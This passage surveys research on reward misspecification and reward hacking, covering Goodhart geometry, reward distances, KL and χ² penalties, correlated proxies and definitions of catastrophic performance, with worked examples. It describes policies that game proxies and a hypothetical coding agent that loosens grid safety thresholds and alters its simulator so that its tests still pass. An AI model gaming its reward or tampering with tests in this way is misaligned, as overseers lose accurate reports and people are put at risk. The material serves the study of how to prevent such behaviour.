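
These formulas describe the fall but don't explain it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for finite decision processes. The occupancy measures of all policies form a region with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Because the return is linear in the occupancy measure, some corner is always optimal. Each reward is a direction in this space. After we remove any part of a reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return, the angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree. At 0° they rank all policies the same way, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

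Suppose a model can give a sound answer (intended reward 1, proxy reward 0.8), a flashy one (0.4 and 1) or a useless one (0 and 0). The angle between the two rewards is about 47°. The model starts by choosing at random, and training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

| Stage | Sound | Flashy | Useless | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
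| Useless answers gone | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At first, training moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the intended return rises because the angle is below 90°. When the probability of the useless answer reaches zero, the path is at the edge of the region and has to turn. Training can then raise the proxy return only by replacing sound answers with flashy ones, which lowers the intended return.

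A slight change in the proxy can also change the optimal policy suddenly. If the proxy reward for the flashy answer were 0.79, full optimisation would produce the sound answer, with an intended return of 1. At 0.81, it produces the flashy answer, with an intended return of 0.4.

In small simulated environments with randomly drawn rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found that optimising a proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 per cent of experiments. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

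They also derive a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the intended reward is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy can lower some reward within θ of the proxy only if φ + θ is more than 90°. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R̂‖,

where distance is measured between occupancy measures and ‖R̂‖ is the length of the proxy's direction, again ignoring anything that affects all policies equally. In the example, moving along the edge gains 0.14 per unit of distance. The threshold is 0.55, so training stops with an intended return of 0.67.

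Under this rule the intended return never falls during training. If the gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, the stopping point also has the best worst case of any point on the path, across all rewards within θ of the proxy. But stopping loses reward whenever the intended return would have kept rising. In the example, the loss would have been 0.09 if the proxy had been exactly right. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the average loss was between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the designer sets θ too low. In the example, training runs to the end for any value below about 11°.

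### Distances between reward functions

To bound the angle, a designer needs to compare rewards in a way that ignores harmless differences. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes the effect of potential shaping by averaging rewards over a fixed distribution of states and actions. It then computes the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. This distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling. EPIC doesn't use the environment dynamics, so it also counts differences on transitions that never happen.

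Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that do use the dynamics and also ignore S′-redistribution. The angle between rewards is one of them. If the proxy ranks π′ at least as high as π, then

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂),

where J is the intended return, *d* is the distance and U is a constant for the environment. They prove a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The corresponding bound for EPIC depends on the size of the reward's entries instead of the range of returns, so it says little when the entries are large but policies hardly differ in return. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and one STARC distance reached 0.87.

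STARC distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulated robot arm, sampling noise led to an estimated distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose exact distance was 0. The estimate for opposite rewards was 1.7, so the ranking was still right, but a designer could not have used the 0.9 estimate to bound the loss.

### Low error on the data, high regret in use

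Developers seldom know either the angle or a STARC distance, but they usually know the reward model's average error on data similar to its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the data give every state and action some probability. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to a policy with high regret. This error-regret mismatch, as the paper calls it, happens because training moves the policy towards situations that were rare in the data.

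For example, a robot can spend each day in the workshop, where the intended reward is 1, or in the cellar, where it is 0. In the data, the robot is in the cellar one day in 1,000. A reward model scores the workshop correctly but gives the cellar a reward of 2. Its average error on the data is only 0.002, but a robot that maximises this reward spends every day in the cellar and earns the lowest possible intended return.

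An average error below 0.001 would rule this out. If the robot had been in the cellar one day in a million, rather than one in 1,000, the error would have to be below one in a million. Testing the reward model on fresh data from the same source may not expose the fault. Even if the robot is in the cellar one day in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 days has a 37 per cent chance of including no cellar days.

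A KL penalty helps less than one might expect. If λ is the weight of the penalty and π₀ is the base policy, the best policy under the penalised objective is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r̂(a)/λ).

Let the base policy visit the cellar as rarely as the data do.

| Penalty weight λ | Days in the cellar | Intended return | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.997 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.87 | 0.5 |
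| 0.1 | 96% | 0.04 | 6.4 |

A penalty weight of 1 is enough for this reward model, but not for every model with a small average error. If *p* is the cellar's share of the data, the robot spends half its days there when the model overrates the cellar by 1 + λ · ln((1 − p)/p). The average error is *p* times that amount, so it goes to zero as *p* does, for any λ. At λ = 1, an average error of 0.008 can send the robot to the cellar half the time when *p* is one in 1,000, and an error of 0.000015 can do so when *p* is one in a million. Fluri and colleagues prove that a small average error can still lead to bad behaviour under the regularisation methods common in RLHF.

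The workshop robot was already behaving well, so training could only make it worse. With a poorer base policy, the intended return may rise before it falls. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), there are five possible outputs, and the proxy overrates two rare, poor ones. As optimisation continues, the intended reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40.

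### The gap between intended and proxy training

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the same formula for the best policy to calculate exactly how much a wrong reward costs. Let N = r̂ − r be the proxy's error on an answer. Training on the proxy gives the same policy as training on the intended reward and then multiplying each answer's probability by e^(N/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Their expression for the intended reward lost is equivalent to

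−Cov(r, e^(N/λ)) / E[e^(N/λ)],

where the covariance and the average are over the answers of the policy trained on the intended reward.

The loss therefore depends on which answers the proxy overrates. If its errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero and there is no loss at a given λ, although the policy moves further from the base model. If it overrates poor answers, lowering λ increases their weight exponentially. The loss itself cannot exceed the range of the intended reward when that reward is bounded, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially.

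They also show that, for bounded rewards, the loss is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error of the proxy under the base model, times the standard deviation of the intended reward. This is consistent with the cellar example because the constant can be as large as exp(2B/λ)/λ if all scores lie between −B and B. For B = 1, that is about 7 at λ = 1 and about 5 billion at λ = 0.1. A low average error is therefore reassuring only when λ, the strength of the penalty, is large compared with the range of the scores.

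The same bound shows when averaging several reward models (ensembling) helps. If developers draw *n* models independently, the difference in intended reward between the policy trained on their average and the policy trained on the mean of all such models shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When that mean equals the intended reward, adding models brings the loss towards zero. If some models overrate the cellar and others underrate it by as much, the average will be about right. But developers often build all the models from the same base model, so the models share mistakes. If every model gives the cellar a 2, the average is also 2. Eisenstein and colleagues had observed this in practice and called it herding.

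Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that developers can also use their formula to estimate the result of training on each candidate reward model without doing any training. To do this, developers score a sample of the base model's answers with each candidate and with a trusted measure of quality. However, the estimates converge slowly when λ is small, because they then depend on rare answers with very high scores, which are the answers most likely to cause trouble.

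### Errors with heavy tails

The formula for the loss is defined only if the average of e^(N/λ) is finite. It is infinite when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy return with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

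Suppose the base policy scores above *t* with probability 1/t³. A new policy that scores above 1,000 one time in 100, instead of one time in a billion, raises the average score by about 10, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.15. Scoring above a million one time in 100,000 raises the average by as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If the base policy's probability of scoring above *t* were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases. The χ² divergence, which depends on the squared ratio of the two policies' probabilities, would penalise these rare, extreme scores far more heavily.

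The new policy gives nearly all the same answers as before, so if quality is light-tailed, the intended return hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the resulting policy is no better than the base policy, not necessarily harmful. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the intended return without limit. Heavy-tailed errors make the bad policies possible, but whether training produces them depends on the training dynamics. Capping the reward prevents them.

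Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores on text from a language model were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. A language model that produced the highest-scoring text 1 per cent of the time would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so their reassuring theorem may not apply even to light-tailed reward models.

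*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores still raises the goal, however the two are correlated. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, and selecting for higher scores drives the goal to its minimum. The goal reaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is thinner, so a thinner tail is not always safer when the error depends on the goal.

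## Proxies that correlate with the intended reward

The bounds on angle and average error show how much a designer could lose by optimising a proxy, but they do not define which losses count as reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues require a definition to exclude absurd proxies, such as the negative of the intended reward, and to set a threshold for failure. The threshold is needed because a chatbot that ends up writing nonsense has clearly hacked its reward model, but one that writes mediocre answers may not have.

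They use a base policy to meet both demands. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with their goal in the behaviour they have in mind, and the base policy represents that behaviour.

- A proxy is ρ-correlated if its correlation with the intended reward is ρ, a number above 0, over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower intended return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of some policy that is optimal for it.

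The two rewards can differ by any amount in states the base policy never visits. Earlier work on robust decision processes limited the difference to a constant in every state, which Laidlaw and colleagues consider unrealistic. Their condition also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a tenth of the intended reward's variance, its correlation with the intended reward is at least 0.9.

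Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this definition to state a guarantee for their repaired rewards, and call it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that training aims for does worse than the base policy on the intended reward, whereas for Skalse and colleagues it is enough that the proxy and the intended reward rank any two policies in opposite orders.

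### Blocked on-ramps

The main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys, so the intended reward is the negative of total commute time. The proxy is the average speed of all the cars. When the self-driving cars imitate a standard model of human driving, higher average speeds coincide with shorter commutes, so the proxy correlates with the intended reward.

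A policy optimised for average speed stops a self-driving car indefinitely on the on-ramp. Nobody behind it can merge, so the cars already on the motorway no longer have to slow down. Suppose that 16 cars on the motorway and 4 on the ramp would all average 15 metres per second if they merged normally. If the 16 speed up to 25 and the 4 stand still, the average rises to 20, but the 4 never finish their commutes. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the base policy's behaviour contains hardly any evidence that average speed can rise while commutes get longer.

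### A lower bound on the improvement

The definition suggests a remedy, which is to improve the proxy return while visiting much the same states as the base policy. To measure the difference, Laidlaw and colleagues multiply each occupancy measure by 1 − γ, so that its entries add up to 1. If *d* is the result for the new policy and d₀ for the base policy, the χ² divergence is

χ² = Σ (d(s, a) − d₀(s, a))² / d₀(s, a).

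They then prove that

intended gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

Each gain is the new policy's return minus the base policy's, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy.

To see why, we can rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy minus ρ times the intended reward then has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain therefore exceeds ρ times the intended gain by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

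If the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy gain and divergence are both 1, the square root is √0.19, or about 0.44, so the intended gain is at least 0.56/0.9, or about 0.63. With the same proxy gain, the bound falls to zero at a divergence of 1/0.19, or about 5.3, and beyond that the new policy may be worse than the base. If human drivers block ramps 1 per cent of the time and the new policy does so half the time, the divergence is about 24, and the bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds about 2.1 standard deviations. If human drivers never block ramps, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

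A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor 1/ρ, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². At a divergence of 1, the bound is therefore at most 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9, 0.27 for 0.5 and 0.05 for 0.1.

In practice, the method maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy times √(1 − ρ²). The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises this objective exactly never does worse than the base, but it may not do better. For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both the proxy and intended returns, but the bound is not positive for any policy.

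### Visits and actions

The usual penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities with which two policies choose each action. Small differences in those probabilities can add up to large differences in the states the policies reach. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller rewarded for saving money on insulin can give slightly less insulin at each step. Its choices stay close to the base policy's while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

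Suppose a patient starts in good health and has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling permanently ill under the base policy, and a 2 per cent chance under a cheaper one. At a discount factor of 0.99, the patient's share of discounted time in good health falls from about a half to a third, yet the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only about 0.004 per step. If the chances are instead 0.1 and 0.2 per cent and the discount factor is 0.999, the loss of health is the same, but the divergence is a tenth as large. Laidlaw and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that no penalty in a very broad family based on action probabilities can rule out reward hacking.

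The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, because its answers do not affect which prompts come next. It returns when developers train language models to act over many turns or use tools.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer χ² to KL because it penalises unusual behaviour more heavily. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base policy, it contributes about 7 to the average that defines the KL divergence and about 1,000 to the average that defines χ².

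### Results in five environments

They tested the definition and the remedy in the traffic and glucose simulations, a pandemic simulation, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had already used the first three to study misspecified rewards. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the intended reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced the intended return to below the base policy's. Each figure below is the median of five training runs with different random seeds, at the best penalty strength.

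| Intended return | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

In traffic and glucose control, the occupancy penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the available improvement over the base policy. In the pandemic simulation, even the best occupancy penalty achieved only about a fifth. For RLHF the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the RLHF row compares only χ² with KL. Their medians differ little, but χ² was more reliable. When another language model judged the answers against the base model's, the five χ² runs won between 52 and 54 per cent of comparisons, while one KL run won only 12 per cent.

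These results depend on choosing the penalty strength by looking at the intended return, which a developer could not do. In traffic, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a median return of about −54,000, almost as bad as no penalty. In the RLHF test, the intended reward was itself a reward model, with 8 billion parameters. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too.

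### The choice of base policy

The verdict depends on the base policy, which the designer is free to choose under the definition. The vacuum robot example shows how much this choice can matter. The robot's original proxy gives a reward of 1 per pickup. The policy that maximises this proxy dumps dirt and cleans it up again, and its intended return is 5.26.

| Base policy | Correlation | Base policy's intended return | Is dumping and re-cleaning reward hacking? |
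|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin between its two actions at every step | 0.62 | 5.00 | No |
| Always cleans a dirty floor, and dumps on a clean one a tenth of the time | 0.14 | 9.17 | Yes |
| Cleans once, then stops | Undefined | 10 | The definition does not apply |

In the last row, the floor is clean at the end of every step, so the intended reward never varies and its correlation with any proxy is undefined. The definition therefore does not apply to the best possible base policy.

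Marklund and colleagues also object that a policy that falls short of a very good base policy may still do no harm, so labelling it "reward hacking" does not show that anyone is worse off. They add that comparison with a single reference point does not measure severity. The unregularised traffic policy, whose losses are 25 times the base policy's, is classified the same way as one that barely falls short. It is easy to report the size of the shortfall too, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, but their definition does not specify how large a shortfall is serious.

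Correlation is also an imperfect test of whether a proxy is reasonable, because potential shaping can change it. Suppose we shape the vacuum robot's intended reward with a potential of −5 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. A pickup then earns −3.5, waiting on a clean floor earns 1.5, and a dump earns 5. Every policy that starts in the dirty room has the same return as before. Yet under the coin-tossing base policy, the shaped reward has a correlation of −0.58 with the original, so it would not count as a proxy under the definition. EPIC avoids this problem because shaping does not affect it.

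### Estimating the correlation

Calculating ρ requires the intended reward. A developer can estimate ρ by asking experts to score a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but the sample, like the test data for the workshop robot, may miss the errors that matter most. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with an intended reward of 1, and half are bad, with an intended reward of −1. The proxy matches these rewards except on one answer in 10,000, which is bad but receives 100. The true correlation is about 0.70, but a sample of 1,000 answers has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such answer. The estimated correlation would then be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

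Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study this problem for language models that serve as judges. They have the experts label answers from a model optimised against the judge, giving extra weight to that model's less likely answers, and use the labels to correct the judge before the final training. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery of users, this reduced reward hacking, whereas labelling the base model's answers did not. Their theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the true reward, which they admit developers usually cannot verify.

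### Gaps at single states

Some papers define reward hacking without a base policy, by comparing the two rewards one situation at a time. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) says reward hacking occurs when the proxy far exceeds the intended reward for some state and action. Singha measures a policy's misalignment by averaging the absolute gap between the two rewards over the situations the policy visits.

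This works for a proxy that gives far too much reward in one state, like the tomato robot's sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. It fails on the vacuum robot. Both rewards give 1 for a pickup and 0 for a dump, so the robot that dumps and re-cleans has an average gap of zero and counts as perfectly aligned. The robot that cleans once and stops has a gap of 1 on every step it waits, or 0.9 on average. Because the proxy never exceeds the intended reward, this standard example of reward hacking does not count as reward hacking under the measure. Adding 100 to every proxy reward would make it count, although in this endless task that would not change how the proxy ranks the robots' behaviour.

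Singha's training method is less open to this objection than the definition. It reduces the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree, or when human annotators do, and it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in the paper's benchmarks. But it cannot correct a mistake that the estimates and annotators all share.

### Training against every correlated reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' method trains on one proxy with a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They find the worst case exactly, which gives a sharper bound:

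intended gain ≥ ρ · proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the two bounds compare as follows.

| χ² divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 5.26 | 0 | 0 |

The new bound is much higher when the policy gains as much on the proxy as its divergence allows. But both the old and new bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so for a given correlation they guarantee an improvement for the same policies. The new bound changes how training ranks those policies.

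Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments. In traffic, its worst-case return was −268 standard deviations, against about −19,600 for the earlier method. These figures leave out any visits to situations the base policy never reached. The base policy's worst case is 0, so an exact solution would never score below that. The new policies' worst cases were negative in all five environments, so none was guaranteed to match the base policy. All five still beat the base policy under the reward that stood in for the intended one. They earned less than the earlier method's policies in traffic, tomato watering and RLHF, and more in the other two.

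A variant of the main method assumes the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features. Designers can then see from the worst-case weights where a policy is vulnerable. For the main method's traffic policy, nearly all the weight fell on the distance between cars.

Both methods need a value for ρ, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge there is no principled way to choose one. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 in traffic and 0.9 in glucose control. With 0.3, the traffic policy earned −750, compared with −1,004 for the base policy. With 0.9, it earned −1,337, less than the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under the definition the method was built on. They suggest starting from a moderate value, or training a policy to minimise regret across all values of ρ, which they have not yet tried.

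## When misspecification is catastrophic

Comparing a system with one base policy shows whether it did worse than that policy, but not how bad the result was. Measuring severity takes two reference points, and the obvious choices are the best and worst intended returns that any policy could achieve. Fluri and colleagues use both, dividing a policy's regret by the difference between them.

Suppose a city is now worth 60 to its owner. The best possible agent would raise this to 100, and razing the city would reduce it to 0. A malicious agent could rebuild it as the city its owner would hate most, worth −10,000.

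| Result | Intended return | Regret | Regret as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible city | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| City left as it is | 60 | 40 | 0.4% |
| City razed | 0 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Worst possible city | −10,000 | 10,100 | 100% |

Regret alone does not show where harm begins, because even leaving the city untouched has a regret of 40. Dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst outcomes makes the harm even harder to see, because the worst outcome is so bad that razing the city looks like a loss of 1 per cent.

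Marklund and colleagues object that the worst case describes a malicious agent, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that does damage as a by-product of pursuing something else. They compare such an agent to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but not as bad as if people had set out to torture them.

### Baseline and orthogonal value

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* proposes two other reference points. The first is the baseline value, V∅, which is the expected intended return if nobody deploys the agent. Any return below V∅ is harmful, but the harm may be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase, so the definition needs a second value to set the scale.

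The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected intended return of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of the intended reward. The sequence must also have the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program can compute. Independence is meaningful here because the definition treats the intended reward as uncertain until the designer specifies it.

For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

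V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

If the city's orthogonal value is 0, its baseline of 60 means that any result of 30 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. Here η is the share of the existing benefits that the agent undoes. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons to expect the baseline to be higher than the orthogonal value: people have already improved the world, they would keep improving it, and evolution has shaped them to want what the world provides, such as oxygen.

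V is an average over everything the designer is unsure of at the start, including which agent the design process will produce, so it can hide a disaster. Suppose a process has a 90% chance of producing an agent that raises the city's value to 70, and a 10% chance of producing one that destroys the city, reducing its value to 0. The average is 63, which is above the baseline, so the process does not count as catastrophic to any degree.

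### A grid with a good cell and a bad cell

The paper calculates both values for a 48 × 48 grid whose edges wrap around. The best place to be is a "seek" cell and the worst is an "avoid" cell, and each is equally likely to be anywhere. If d⁺ and d⁻ are the numbers of steps from a cell *s* to the seek and avoid cells, the reward is

r(s) = exp(−d⁺²/50) − exp(−d⁻²/50).

A sequence of cells chosen without any information about the reward is on average as close to one special cell as to the other. Its expected reward is 0 at every step, so the orthogonal value is 0.

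By the time the agent becomes available, people have brought the state fairly close to the seek cell, and the average reward at that distance is about 0.41. If the state stayed there for ever, the return would be about 4.1 at a discount factor of 0.9. But people keep working, and on each step they have an 80 per cent chance of moving the state one cell closer. That adds about 3.7, for a baseline of about 7.8.

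An agent is therefore 0.5-catastrophic if it returns 3.9 or less. An agent that froze the world as it found it would return 4.1, making it 0.47-catastrophic even though it destroys nothing. The baseline includes progress that people have yet to make, so preventing that progress counts as a loss.

### Why a simple world is a ruined one

Marklund and colleagues accept that nobody would call any path through this grid a catastrophe, so they use Minecraft to connect the definition with the ordinary meaning of the word. Their world has 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, each holding one of 440 types of block. A player has spent a long time building towards a city that the designer wants. The designer dreads cities where every building looks like a giant spider.

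One simple distribution picks a state of this world uniformly at random, which almost always gives a meaningless jumble of blocks. It takes 12 characters of Python, not counting the wrapper that every program shares. Another short program fills the whole world with air. The researchers argue that no program of 12 characters or fewer is likely to produce a good city, because it would have to describe the parks and buildings. A program that short is also unlikely to produce spider buildings, for the same reason. The orthogonal value should therefore be far below the baseline and far above the worst case. They give an informal argument for this, not a proof.

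The argument also depends on the programming language used to describe states. Someone could design a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description of any state, and a very simple distribution could then produce that city every time. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological and expect all common ones to agree. They prove that, in any language, a simple distribution cannot give much probability to a complex state. Each extra character in a state's shortest description divides the upper limit on its probability by the number of characters in the alphabet. But the language determines which states are complex, and it remains an open question why simple states should be undesirable in the languages people use.

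The argument fails in very small worlds, where good states can be as simple as bad ones. Suppose that in the simplest distribution for the vacuum robot's room, a fair coin toss decides at each step whether the floor is clean. The orthogonal value is then 5. If the room starts clean, the baseline is 10 and the dumping robot's 4.74 is below the orthogonal value. By the definition, this is fully catastrophic, though the only harm is a floor that is dirty half the time. If the room starts dirty, the baseline is 0, which is below the orthogonal value, so the definition no longer makes sense.

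### Earlier reference values

The same three researchers had used different reference values in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). The higher one, called contemporary value, is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless.

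The lower one, primordial value, is the best expected result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function chosen with no such information. For example, if the reward came from an untrained network that scored camera images, a superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to produce whatever images happened to score well.

Marklund and colleagues later replaced primordial value with orthogonal value, which does not involve an agent. Primordial value depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve, and this is not obvious in most environments. They also reject random actions as a reference point. Pressing random keys in Minecraft changes almost nothing, but random actions could be disastrous in another environment.

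### How much information a safe proxy needs

The March paper concerns what it calls consequentialist rewards, which depend only on outcomes. A designer can use one to reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. It also leaves the agent free to use methods that nobody considered.

In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so the code still passes. Engineers could correct either fault once they knew about it, but they cannot list every fault like these in advance.

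The paper's main theorem puts a number on this difficulty. The agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy. If its expected intended reward is to reach a safety threshold V†, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) · [V† log₂(V†/v) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about the intended reward. Here *v* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, so it describes what an agent with an uninformed goal would achieve. The number *p* is the attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The attainability is the largest of these averages.

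Suppose the threshold is 0.5, *v* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million. The bracketed term is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by *p* gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is worth 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and one outcome in 100 is safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designer has to fix the proxy without knowing which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group, so the designer needs a proxy that ranks a safe outcome first in every group. Making the top-ranked outcome in one group safe half the time, instead of 1 per cent of the time, takes at least 2.33 bits of information. If outcomes are unrelated, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the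 designer has to supply at least that many bits for each of the million groups.

A total of 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. A human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. The bound becomes prohibitive only when attainability is much lower. If attainability is one in a trillion, the bound is 2.3 trillion bits. The other factor matters less in this range, because lowering *v* from 0.01 to 0.0001 only raises that factor from 2.33 to 5.64.

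*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests much larger quantities for the coding agent. In that example, an outcome is the complete record of the prompts, data and logs the agent will encounter, and specifying one might take terabytes. Since any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, the designer might need to specify millions or billions of alternatives. These figures are illustrations, not estimates from a real system.

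### When outcomes resemble one another

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, because someone who says that hospitals must not lose power has rated a vast number of outcomes at once.

The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version of the theorem. This version groups outcomes into cells, with the same reward for every outcome in a cell and independent rewards across cells. An agent can then generalise perfectly within a cell and not at all between cells. The bound has the same form, but *p* is now the attainability of a whole cell.

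This could greatly reduce the bound. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, a cell has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the bound is about 3.7 bits. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, that chance is still one in a million, and the bound remains at 2.3 million bits.

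The March paper makes the second assumption for a deterministic environment, on the grounds that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and concludes that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, which seems too strong for broad categories of outcomes. For example, there are many ways to keep a hospital supplied with power, and a capable agent that finds one blocked can often use another.

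Both versions of the theorem also assume that what people want gives no information about what is attainable. This assumption fits poorly with the paper's later remark about oxygen, because evolution has given people wants that their surroundings can often satisfy.

### Limited optimisation

Under these assumptions, an agent that fully maximises a proxy with too little information does worse than one that acts with no information. But the proxy can still be useful to a less capable agent. The March paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. For any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information improves on the contemporary value if the agent optimises it gently enough.

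The agent in this theorem starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. It then maximises λ times the proxy return minus the KL divergence from that mixture, so λ sets how strongly it optimises the proxy. In the proof, the proxy is a small multiple of the intended reward plus random noise. When λ is close to zero, the intended return rises with λ at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance of intended returns within the mixture.

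For example, suppose the mixture contains two policies that look equally good beforehand, but one will return 1 and the other 0, so the variance of the return is 0.25. If the proxy is a tenth of the intended reward plus noise, the expected return still rises at first, by 0.025 per unit of λ, because the noise favours neither policy on average.

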